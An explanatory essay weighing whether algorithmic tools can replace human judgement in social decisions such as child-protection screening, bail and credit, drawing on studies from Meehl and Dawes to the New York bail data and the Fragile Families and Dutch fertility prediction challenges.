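# Can AI Tools Replace Human Judgement in Complex Social Decisions?

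## The claim, the reply and the parts of a social decision

Courts, welfare offices, lenders and employers use software to help decide whom to release on bail, which families to investigate, whom to lend to and whose contract to end. These are social decisions, meaning that an institution or official makes them and their results depend on how the people affected respond to the decision and to one another. They call for judgement, which means deciding what matters in a case, predicting the likely results of each option, and weighing those results. Lawyers, economists, computer scientists and the officials who run the systems disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can take over that judgement or only assist it.

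### Four tasks in one phone call

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how one large county in Colorado handles them. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the referrals that have come in since they last met. One member looks up records while another takes notes on what the caller alleged, the family's earlier contact with the agency and any criminal history. Within minutes the team must decide whether to send an investigator, which it does in about 30 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining families are offered voluntary help. The rest hear nothing, and often never learn that anyone reported them.

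The team has to do four things in those minutes. The first is to predict what will happen to the child. The second is to estimate the treatment effect of a visit, which is the economists' term for how much an action changes an outcome compared with not taking it. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, which a visit would lower to 38 per cent, and another has a 15 per cent chance, which a visit would lower to 5 per cent. A team with one free investigator and only the two forecasts would send her to the first child, although visiting the second would prevent more harm.

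Then the team has to weigh the results. A child it passes over may go on suffering, and some of these children die. A needless investigation intrudes on a family and takes up hours that another child needed. The team can't work out from a probability how many needless visits are worth one child found in time. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, make the same point about criminal sentencing: an algorithm can try to predict whether someone will reoffend, but how much that risk should count towards the sentence is a moral question.

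Last, somebody has to answer for the choice, which means giving reasons to the family or a court, correcting any mistake and taking the blame. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, says the European Union restricts fully automated decisions so that a human remains answerable when an outcome changes someone's life.

### How the tools produce an output

A risk score is a number that ranks cases by the estimated probability of a stated outcome, computed from past records. To build the one in Colorado, the designers took about 500,000 records of children in referrals from 2010 to 2014 and noted which children the authorities removed from home within two years. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns facts about a case into a probability:

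$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Each $x$ is a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each $b$ is a weight. The fitting procedure sets the weights so that the formula best matches the past cases. The designers used a version called the LASSO, which adds a penalty for large weights. The penalty reduces many weights to zero, so the formula uses only some of the several hundred candidate facts. For a new referral, the software fills in the family's facts, computes $p$ and displays a band from 1 to 20.

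Grimon and Mills report that, for a randomly chosen pair of children, one later removed and one not, the formula ranks the removed child higher about 76 per cent of the time. The chance of removal is under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20, so even in the top band removal is slightly less likely than not. The workers could see these percentages, but they seem to have discussed only the band. Most of the predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with the agency, and the allegation in the present call is not an input. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may therefore score low, even though state law requires the team to investigate.

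All scoring of this kind assumes that the past behaviour of a group of people indicates how someone with comparable characteristics will behave. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) stated this assumption plainly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit.

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal weights so that the real continuation becomes more probable. Further training on sample answers, and on ratings of the model's own answers, makes it follow instructions. When a caseworker pastes in the notes of a hotline call and asks for advice, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same notes can produce different advice on two runs.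 Many current models write out a long stretch of intermediate reasoning in the same way before they answer. If a researcher tells the model to answer as an anxious father of three would, the procedure is the same, but the text begins with that description. Unlike the Colorado score, a language model can process the caller's own words. But its advice need not forecast any stated outcome, which makes it harder to check against records.

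### From decision aid to substitution

Either kind of output can play more than one role in a decision. A decision aid supplies one input, such as a forecast or a ranking, to a person, who makes the decision. Under substitution, the tool's output is the decision, and no one is free to depart from it. A range of arrangements falls between the two.

At one end of the range, the tool gives information. In the Colorado county, the teams could consult the score or ignore it, and they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they had access to it. Next comes a recommendation, where the software proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. With a default, the action goes ahead unless somebody steps in. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which has used a similar score since 2016, now uses defaults for part of its caseload. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human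 Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 sets the case to "investigate", and a score of 1 to 12 sets it to "do not investigate" if every child is at least seven. In these cases the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the number. Supervisors can override the setting and regularly do. At the other end, the software's decisions take effect automatically. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports the Dutch privacy regulator's finding that Uber's systems could suspend drivers whom the company suspected of fraud or whose ratings it judged too low.

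An organisation's own description of its arrangement is weak evidence of where it stands in this range. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The agency replied that it only sent information to its clients, who made the actual decisions. The CJEU looked at what the clients did. On the facts before it, they almost always refused a bank loan to a consumer whose score was too low. The court ruled that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judges were also concerned about who could explain the outcome, because SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy in refusing to tell the applicant how it weighted her data, and a bank generally does not have that information.

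Cases where the tool is wrong provide better evidence. In the first year of the Allegheny score, a fault made the system display some scores incorrectly. Researchers later found that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the faulty ones on their screens. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites this as a sign that its staff do not follow the tool blindly. It is a good sign, though the department is reviewing its own system. In the same review, the department cites interviews in which some screeners described pressure to follow the tool and a reluctance to take on the extra work of disagreeing with it.

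### The argument against substitution

The argument runs as follows.

1. The consequences of a social decision run largely through the reactions of the people it affects.
2. Those reactions depend on how people understand the decision.
3. People's reactions affect one another.
4. A tool that learns from records captures none of this well enough.
5. So such a tool cannot replace human judgement in social decisions.

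The hotline illustrates the first three premises. A mother may accept services if she sees the investigator's visit as an offer of help, but if she sees it as a threat, she may stop taking her child to the clinic, where a nurse might report her again. Her neighbours hear about the visit and draw their own conclusions. Three quarters of the county's referrals come from teachers, police officers, doctors and others legally required to report, and they too may change what they report once they see what the agency does with their reports. The reply to the argument is consistent with all of this.

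The argument depends mostly on premise 4. To support it, Solove and Matsumi argue that turning a life into data keeps what people did but drops their reasons for doing it. They add that predictions about people lead to interventions, which change the future being predicted. Both points count against a score like Colorado's. But some of what that score leaves out is missing for mundane technical reasons. The caller's account is not an input because the county does not upload the text of incoming referrals to the state servers on which the designers built the tool. This is a limit of one region's computer systems, and better data transfer or a language model could remove it.

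The argument also has a gap between premises 4 and 5. "Not well enough" needs a standard, and the conclusion follows only if the people who would otherwise decide meet that standard, or at least come closer to it than the tool does.

### The reply

Defenders of such tools focus on this gap. Przegalinska's *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* responds to a paper by Dariusz Jemielniak, who holds that AI erodes the rationality of organisations. She objects that he measures AI against idealised human judgement. Real officials work inside hierarchies, routines and performance targets that distort the sensitivity to context that critics value. She grants that current narrow systems cannot assess whether a problem has been framed correctly, but observes that many human decision-makers have the same difficulty.

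Allegheny County's records from before 2016 show how flawed the human judgement that a tool would replace can be. According to an analysis cited in the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff did not investigate 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases but did investigate 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because it is not always a mistake to leave a high-risk family uninvestigated. The caller may have alleged nothing that the law counts as maltreatment. The inconsistency between decisions is harder to excuse. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), written by the tool's designers, notes that a father's recent criminal record might help to trigger an investigation for one child while staff ignored the same fact for another.

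The second half of the reply, which does not depend on the first, is that a tool can help with one of the four tasks without mastering the rest. A forecast of whether a child will be removed from home may help a team that then works out for itself what a visit would achieve. Randomised trials by Grimon and Mills and by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found gains from scores used in this way.

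The two halves support different conclusions. If people judge badly enough, we have reason to consider replacing them. If a tool helps with one task, we have reason to use it as a decision aid, and even someone who accepts all five steps of the argument above can agree with that. The Allegheny designers agreed, writing that nobody had ever intended the algorithm to replace human decision-making. Solove and Matsumi dispute both halves, which they call the "Awful Human Argument" and the "Better Together Argument". They challenge the second by citing studies in which people defer to automated systems, overlook their errors, or depart from their output in ways that make the result less accurate. If that pattern is general, keeping a person in charge is not enough to ensure a good decision.

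### Three readings of "cannot"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "cannot" in the conclusion. Solove and Matsumi write both that algorithms are "not yet prepared" to handle the emotional and moral side of decisions about humans and that they "might never be able" to. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

If "cannot" means cannot in principle, a list of failures won't establish the claim, because the next system may succeed where the last one failed. The claim needs an argument that human deciders have access to something no computation could supply, and that argument is most likely to come from philosophical accounts of understanding. Limits on prediction are not enough, because human judges face them too. For example, whether a prisoner will reoffend depends partly on the sentence and on what happens in prison, so on Solove and Matsumi's account there is no fixed answer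 at the time of sentencing.

A claim about present systems applies only to the time it is made. Testing it requires comparing current tools with current deciders on the same kinds of case, using an outcome that neither controls. Hospital admissions, for example, serve better here than the agency's own later decisions. Such a comparison covers only the task and the kind of tool it tests. The record of a regression on referral histories from the early 2010s, whether good or bad, is poor evidence about a 2026 language model that reads the caller's account.

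"Cannot" may also mean should not, even if the tool could do the job. The deputy chair of the Dutch regulator took this position when it announced the Uber fine, saying that a computer "should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences for someone are major. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as the rule on automated decisions and the duty to inform people about the use of their data. Xinhua reports that the violations were a lack of proper information and of adequate human review, neither of which depends on how often the software was wrong. Uber said it would appeal.

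Accuracy figures cannot settle a claim of this sort, but they do help show how much harm acting on it could do. If a tool were far better than people at finding children in danger, insisting on a human decision would leave some of those children unprotected. Evidence about whether people can obtain reasons and get errors corrected is more directly relevant. Legislatures have reached different conclusions. EU law prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless a contract requires them, a statute authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Rijo notes that the United Kingdom has permitted them since February 2026, subject to safeguards and with an exception for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

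## Simple statistical rules against expert judgement

Psychologists have compared expert forecasts with statistical ones for about a century, and their results are the best evidence in favour of narrow tools. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl knew of when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) was a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. For each person, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made predictions too. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count produced a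 prediction for everyone.

### Meehl's comparison and the larger one that followed

By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked how best to combine a set of facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, somebody thinks the facts over, often in a meeting with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, a table or a tally, turns the facts into a forecast. The facts can be subjective, since an equation can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn as easily as a test score.

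In every study the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. One early study, from 1943, compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation based on an aptitude test and high-school marks. The counsellors had both, plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

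*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison between experts and statistical methods on a much larger scale, using 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The experts included doctors, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees, and the outcomes ranged from psychiatric diagnoses to parole violations. The review counted one method as clearly better only if its advantage was at least about as large as the difference between being right 50 per cent of the time and 60 per cent. The statistical method was clearly better in 64 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. On average, the statistical forecasts were about 10 per cent more accurate.

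Grove and Meehl looked for a pattern in the eight exceptions that would point to a field where experts excel, but found none. They attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that experts had in most of the studies. No study gave the formula more information than the expert. Experience and professional training made almost no difference.

Nearly half the studies were ties, though. Grove and Meehl count these in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply an equation. But an agency that wants a person in charge for another reason, such as having someone who can answer to the family, could just as fairly count the ties in favour of human judgement.

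### Why the rules win

Unlike a statistical rule, an expert weighs the same facts differently from one day to the next. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe this inconsistency in criminal courts, where a judge treats similar cases differently on different days.

A little algebra shows the cost. Split an expert's forecast $J$ into a steady part $M$, which always follows from the facts in the same way, and a part $e$ that varies with mood, fatigue or the previous case. If $e$ has no relation to $M$ or to the outcome $Y$, then

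$$\operatorname{corr}(J,Y)=\operatorname{corr}(M,Y)\times\frac{\sigma_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where each $\sigma$ measures how widely a quantity varies, and a correlation of 0 means no linear relation while 1 means a perfect one. When the two parts vary equally, the fraction is about 0.71, so an expert whose steady policy would correlate 0.50 with the outcome achieves only 0.35.

Psychologists can estimate the consistent part of an expert's judgement by fitting a linear formula to the expert's past judgements, without information about what happened to the people judged. They then use the formula in place of the expert. Dawes (1979) gathered several such studies in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each, and every one of them was less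 accurate than the formula fitted to their own predictions.

Dawes tested whether this result shows, as it seems to, that experts have sound policies but apply them unevenly. He drew the weights at random, keeping only the direction of each variable, so that better test scores still counted in a student's favour. He also gave every variable the same weight. The figures are average correlations with the real outcome.

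| Prediction | Experts or students | Formula copied from each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

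Random weights did about as well as the weights copied from the judges, or better. Most of the formula's advantage therefore came from applying some reasonable set of weights every time, rather than from the judges' particular weights.

Equal weights beat fitted ones in three rows. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need at least 15 or 20 cases per variable to outperform equal ones. The Illinois grades came from 90 students and ten variables, or nine students per variable. The psychiatric data had about 78 patients per variable (861 patients and 11 test scores), and there the fitted formula predicted much better. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee deserves some caution because it comes from only 23 students.

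Dawes gives an example of the kind of choice involved. One applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be useless, because the test score would swamp the grades. The remedy is to express each number as a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). Suppose applicants average 650 on the test and 3.5 in grades, with standard deviations of 75 and 0.25. Then:

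- First applicant: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53
- Second applicant: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

The second applicant ranks higher, and would stay ahead until the test counted about 1.7 times as much as grades. The choice of weights can therefore matter for two close applicants, but it matters much less across a whole pool. Even if two variables are unrelated, scores that give the first variable double weight correlate 0.80 with scores that give the second double weight. The correlation is higher if the variables tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do.

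A simple formula can also distinguish happy marriages from unhappy ones. Dawes and a colleague took records from 42 couples and subtracted the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. This suggests that relationships are not too subtle for arithmetic, although the result matches how couples already rated themselves and does not forecast anything. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that the order of the questions matters because counting arguments may itself provoke a crisis, as when one woman did the count and decided to file for divorce.

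Experts are still needed to identify which variables matter and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and Dawes thinks people are good at this. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded particular features of each sample and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival.

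### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to statistical rules. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would disregard the equation in that case. A designer can't include every such fact in a formula because each is too rare to show up in the records, but together these facts may affect many people.

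Grove and Meehl argue that when experts overrule a statistical rule, they tend to be wrong. Suppose an expert agrees with the rule on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and overrules it on the other 200. The expert and the rule are equally accurate on the 800. On each of the 200, exactly one of them is right, so the expert is more accurate overall only if they are right on more than 100. Grove and Meehl base their conclusion on comparative studies, in which experts rarely come out ahead. Because there were many ties, for many of the studies it would be safer to conclude that overrides are no better than a coin toss, which still means that they don't improve accuracy.

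They think the analogy misleads people because a broken leg is an unusual kind of fact. Anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows how it would affect a person's plans for the evening. When a parole board decides that a prisoner has changed, both the change and its effect on his later conduct are much less certain.

Experts depart from a statistical rule either because they have noticed something special about a case or because they have weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that the bad overrides may outweigh the good ones, in which case a ban on overriding would lose the good ones too. They suggest that experts should overrule a formula only on very clear grounds, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

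*Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority of the judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were more cautious about defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. So some people do spot "broken legs", the unusual facts that a formula misses, but on these figures most judges don't do so reliably. The case for overriding a tool also depends on how much the tool leaves out. The Colorado child-protection score omits the allegation in the present call, so its users have good grounds to depart from it more often than users of a fuller formula would.

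### Bail in New York

Most of the older studies concerned diagnoses and grades. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to judges in New York City, who decide after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law this decision depends on what the judge expects the defendant to do if released, so the task is close to pure prediction.

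The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 reached a release decision. The researchers trained gradient boosted trees on facts such as the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. This method builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The researchers used "crime" mainly to mean failure to appear in court.

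Checking the algorithm against the judges was harder than building it. The data show whether released defendants turned up for trial, but not whether jailed defendants would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to using data from the decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record is risky, because the judge may have jailed them for something she saw in the courtroom.

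Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York courts assign cases almost at random among judges working in the same courtroom and shift, so those judges should see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one 80. If the algorithm jails the 10 of the lenient judge's 90 with the highest predicted risk, 80 remain released, the same number as under the strict judge. Because the lenient judge actually released those 80, the records show whether each of them missed court. The researchers can then compare how many in each group missed court without guessing what anyone would have done.

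The method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For these defendants, the researchers ran their simulations under different assumptions about how much the judges saw that was not in the records.

The version published in 2018 reports gains of up to 24.7 per cent less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail with no more crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and so did the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The team found similar results in national data.

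These effects are large, and the random allocation makes them more credible than a plain comparison of records would. But they are upper estimates from a simulation in which release follows the algorithm exactly. When judges in a randomised trial received a score but could ignore it, researchers found no significant change in the judges' error rates.

### What the judges get wrong

In the New York data, the additional people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges tended to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious.

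Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Dawes's exercise, training a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing people according to that model would have led to less crime than the judges' own decisions. In the student-grades study, the people predicting grades saw only the facts in the formula. Bail judges also see the defendant and hear the lawyers, and a model of their decisions can't use what they learn that way. The model still did better, which suggests that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than the extra information helped.

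*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) looks for judges' errors using a test from Rambachan's earlier work, which allows for values such as deliberate leniency towards young defendants. Such leniency could explain why a judge releases a risky 20-year-old and jails a safer 40-year-old, but not why she releases high-risk 20-year-olds and jails low-risk ones. She might still have a good reason if she knows something about the jailed group that the records omit. To check this, the test uses the records of more lenient judges, who released many people similar to those she jailed, to put an upper limit on how often the jailed group could have missed court. If that limit is below the rate among the high-risk people she released, no private information can account for her choices.

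Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between them. At least 20 per cent of these judges made systematic mistakes, mostly by reacting too little to differences in risk. The test errs in the judges' favour, so the true share may be higher. But it assumes that the researchers have correctly listed the traits a judge might care about for their own sake. If a judge also wants to spare parents, for example, and parents miss court more often, a deliberate policy would look like an error. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the figures may not describe its courts today.

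The same data show unequal treatment. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) compared white and Black defendants, adjusting for their average risk of misconduct. They attribute about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to judges' decisions rather than differences in risk. For parole, Laqueur and Copus (2024) found that boards keep many low-risk people in prison past their minimum sentence.

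This evidence supports giving judges some help, but the case for replacing them is weaker. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that a statistical rule did better than judges in cases where the judges made systematic mistakes. When he replaced every decision with the rule, whether it did better depended on how one weighed detention against missed court dates. The choice of tool matters too. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score that many American courts use, misclassified more defendants than the judges did and called for cash bail too often.

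*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* is therefore not evidence that tools already in use work well. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 variables, predicts no better than untrained people recruited online. Those people got immediate feedback on each answer, which real judges never get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that human accuracy was considerably worse in studies without such feedback. *Psychological AI* recommends selecting a few variables and rounding their weights, a method much closer to Dawes's.

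### Repeated cases with one measurable outcome

All these comparisons need many similar cases and a recorded outcome for each. Grades, survival and missed court dates meet that condition. Rearrest meets it less well, since it depends partly on where the police patrol, and the Colorado score predicts removal from home, which is itself an official decision. In sentencing, judges also consider what the offender deserves, so a sentence that departs from the risk score is not necessarily a mistake. A school district that redesigns its timetable once has no past redesigns on record to fit or test a rule.

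Dawes thought equal weights could help even where there is no single outcome to predict. His example is a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably and opponents feared worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them. The policymakers named stopping power, injury to the person shot and danger to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal and found a bullet that stopped people better than the old one with less risk of injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it. But nobody could check the weights as Dawes had checked those for student grades, because the parties had never agreed on a single result to measure.

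## From predicting a person's future to choosing what to do

A formula can make fewer mistakes than a judge and still make many. Courts and agencies act on one case at a time, so they need to know how often a forecast is wrong as well as whether it is more accurate than their staff's judgement.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was one, three, five and nine. Over time they added interviews with teachers and the children, psychological tests and home visits. By 2017 they had also collected data for age 15 but had not yet released them to outsiders. Before the release, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a prediction competition, which they describe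 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, along with the age-15 results for half of them, and had to predict the results for the other half. There were six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), eviction, material hardship in the household, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the carer took part in job training. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored each entry with

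$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average in the data that entrants could see. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect.

The best $R^2$ scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because $R^2$ uses squared errors, even these scores make the predictions look slightly better than they are. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than if one guessed the average every time, and an $R^2$ of 0.05 means that it is about 2.5 per cent smaller.

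The organisers also built a benchmark that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) when the child was nine. The winning entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many entries were worse. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for the families who experienced the event, the ones an agency would most want to find.

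### Unmeasured facts, later events and small samples

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Many of the children they chose had grades much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted.

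They divide the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(X)$ into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in results among people who look identical in the data. No method can remove it without new information. The second part, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such people, and it depends on the method and the number of cases.

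The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last measurement at age nine, her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. Lola's average was 3.75 out of 4, against a forecast of 3.04. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school, but the survey had not recorded her network of helpers. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it did not capture the physical fights between them. Her average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

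Charles's case shows that the outcome can also be a poor measure. He usually did his online schooling in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but he spent the one term used to measure the outcome in the basement playing video games. His average that term was 1.75, against a forecast of 3.15. His grades later recovered.

Stories collected afterwards call for some caution, because a family that knows how things turned out will find a cause. The researchers kept the lead interviewer unaware of each child's grades and forecast, which helps, but the families knew the grades. The researchers also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because different things mattered in different lives.

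Learning error is high because the teams had grades for only 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 weights to estimate. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder, so collecting more facts about each family does not guarantee a better forecast.

### Larger registers and newer models

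If small samples were the main problem, a whole country's records should improve predictions. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report a similar competition in the Netherlands in 2024, in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. One dataset was a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other was the national registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties for nearly six million people.

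The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that were predicted. The best model using register data scored 0.59, where 1 is perfect. It correctly predicted 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model scored 0.76, partly because births were more common in the survey sample. But the register model still did no better when the researchers tested both models on the same people.

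The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, and when. A formula using only those answers scored 0.64, and most of the survey models failed to beat it. So asking people can provide some of the information missing from the records, although their answers would be less reliable if something depended on them, as when a defendant says he intends to come to court because he wants to be released.

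Adding data beyond about 100,000 people brought little improvement, and newer methods did not help either. Both winners used gradient boosted trees, the same method as the New York bail study. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, scored 0.57 on the registers after training on sequences of life events. A language model tuned on life histories written as text got the same score.

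The Dutch team also estimated part of the role of luck, because doctors know roughly how likely conception is in a given month and how often pregnancies fail. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined everything except those biological chances and the failure of contraception. A model given all three facts scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. Chance of this kind therefore limits how accurate predictions can be, but the register model scored well below that limit. The gap comes from missing facts, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

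Work with language models has continued since that competition. *LifeSentence*, by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), describes a model with 24 billion weights, tuned on survey histories written as sentences so that it can draw on what it learned from general text. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that such models also work well at predicting who will move home from register histories written as text. This approach could reduce learning error, since a model already trained on a lot of text about divorce and redundancy may need fewer cases. It can't give the model knowledge of future events, such as the death of Bella's father.

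People face the same limit, so it is no reason to prefer a caseworker's forecast to a formula's. Either way, an agency should expect a forecast about one family to be wrong fairly often.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by effect

Even if the forecasts are right, an agency still faces the problem of the two children reported to the child-protection hotline, where the one at higher risk had less to gain from a visit. Suppose a school has one place on a tutoring scheme and two candidates. Student A has an 80 per cent chance of dropping out, which tutoring would lower to 78 per cent. Student B has a 40 per cent chance, which tutoring would lower to 20 per cent.

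Write $Y(0)=1$ if a student would drop out without help, and $Y(1)=1$ if the student would drop out with it. For students with recorded facts $x$, the risk and the treatment effect are

$$r(x)=P(Y(0)=1\mid x)\qquad \tau(x)=P(Y(0)=1\mid x)-P(Y(1)=1\mid x)$$

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Student B | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

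If the school ranks students by risk, it tutors A and prevents 0.02 dropouts in expectation, compared with 0.20 if it ranks by treatment effect and tutors B. With a hundred places and many students of each kind, the expected number of dropouts prevented would rise from two to 20.

How often the rankings disagree depends on how the help works. If tutoring cut everyone's risk of dropping out by a quarter, the students at highest risk would gain the most, and the school could use a risk score to choose whom to tutor. If it halved everyone's odds of dropping out, a student at 90 per cent would fall to 82, one at 50 to 33, and one at 20 to 11, so the school should start with students in the middle. The school can't learn which pattern it faces from a forecast of who will drop out.

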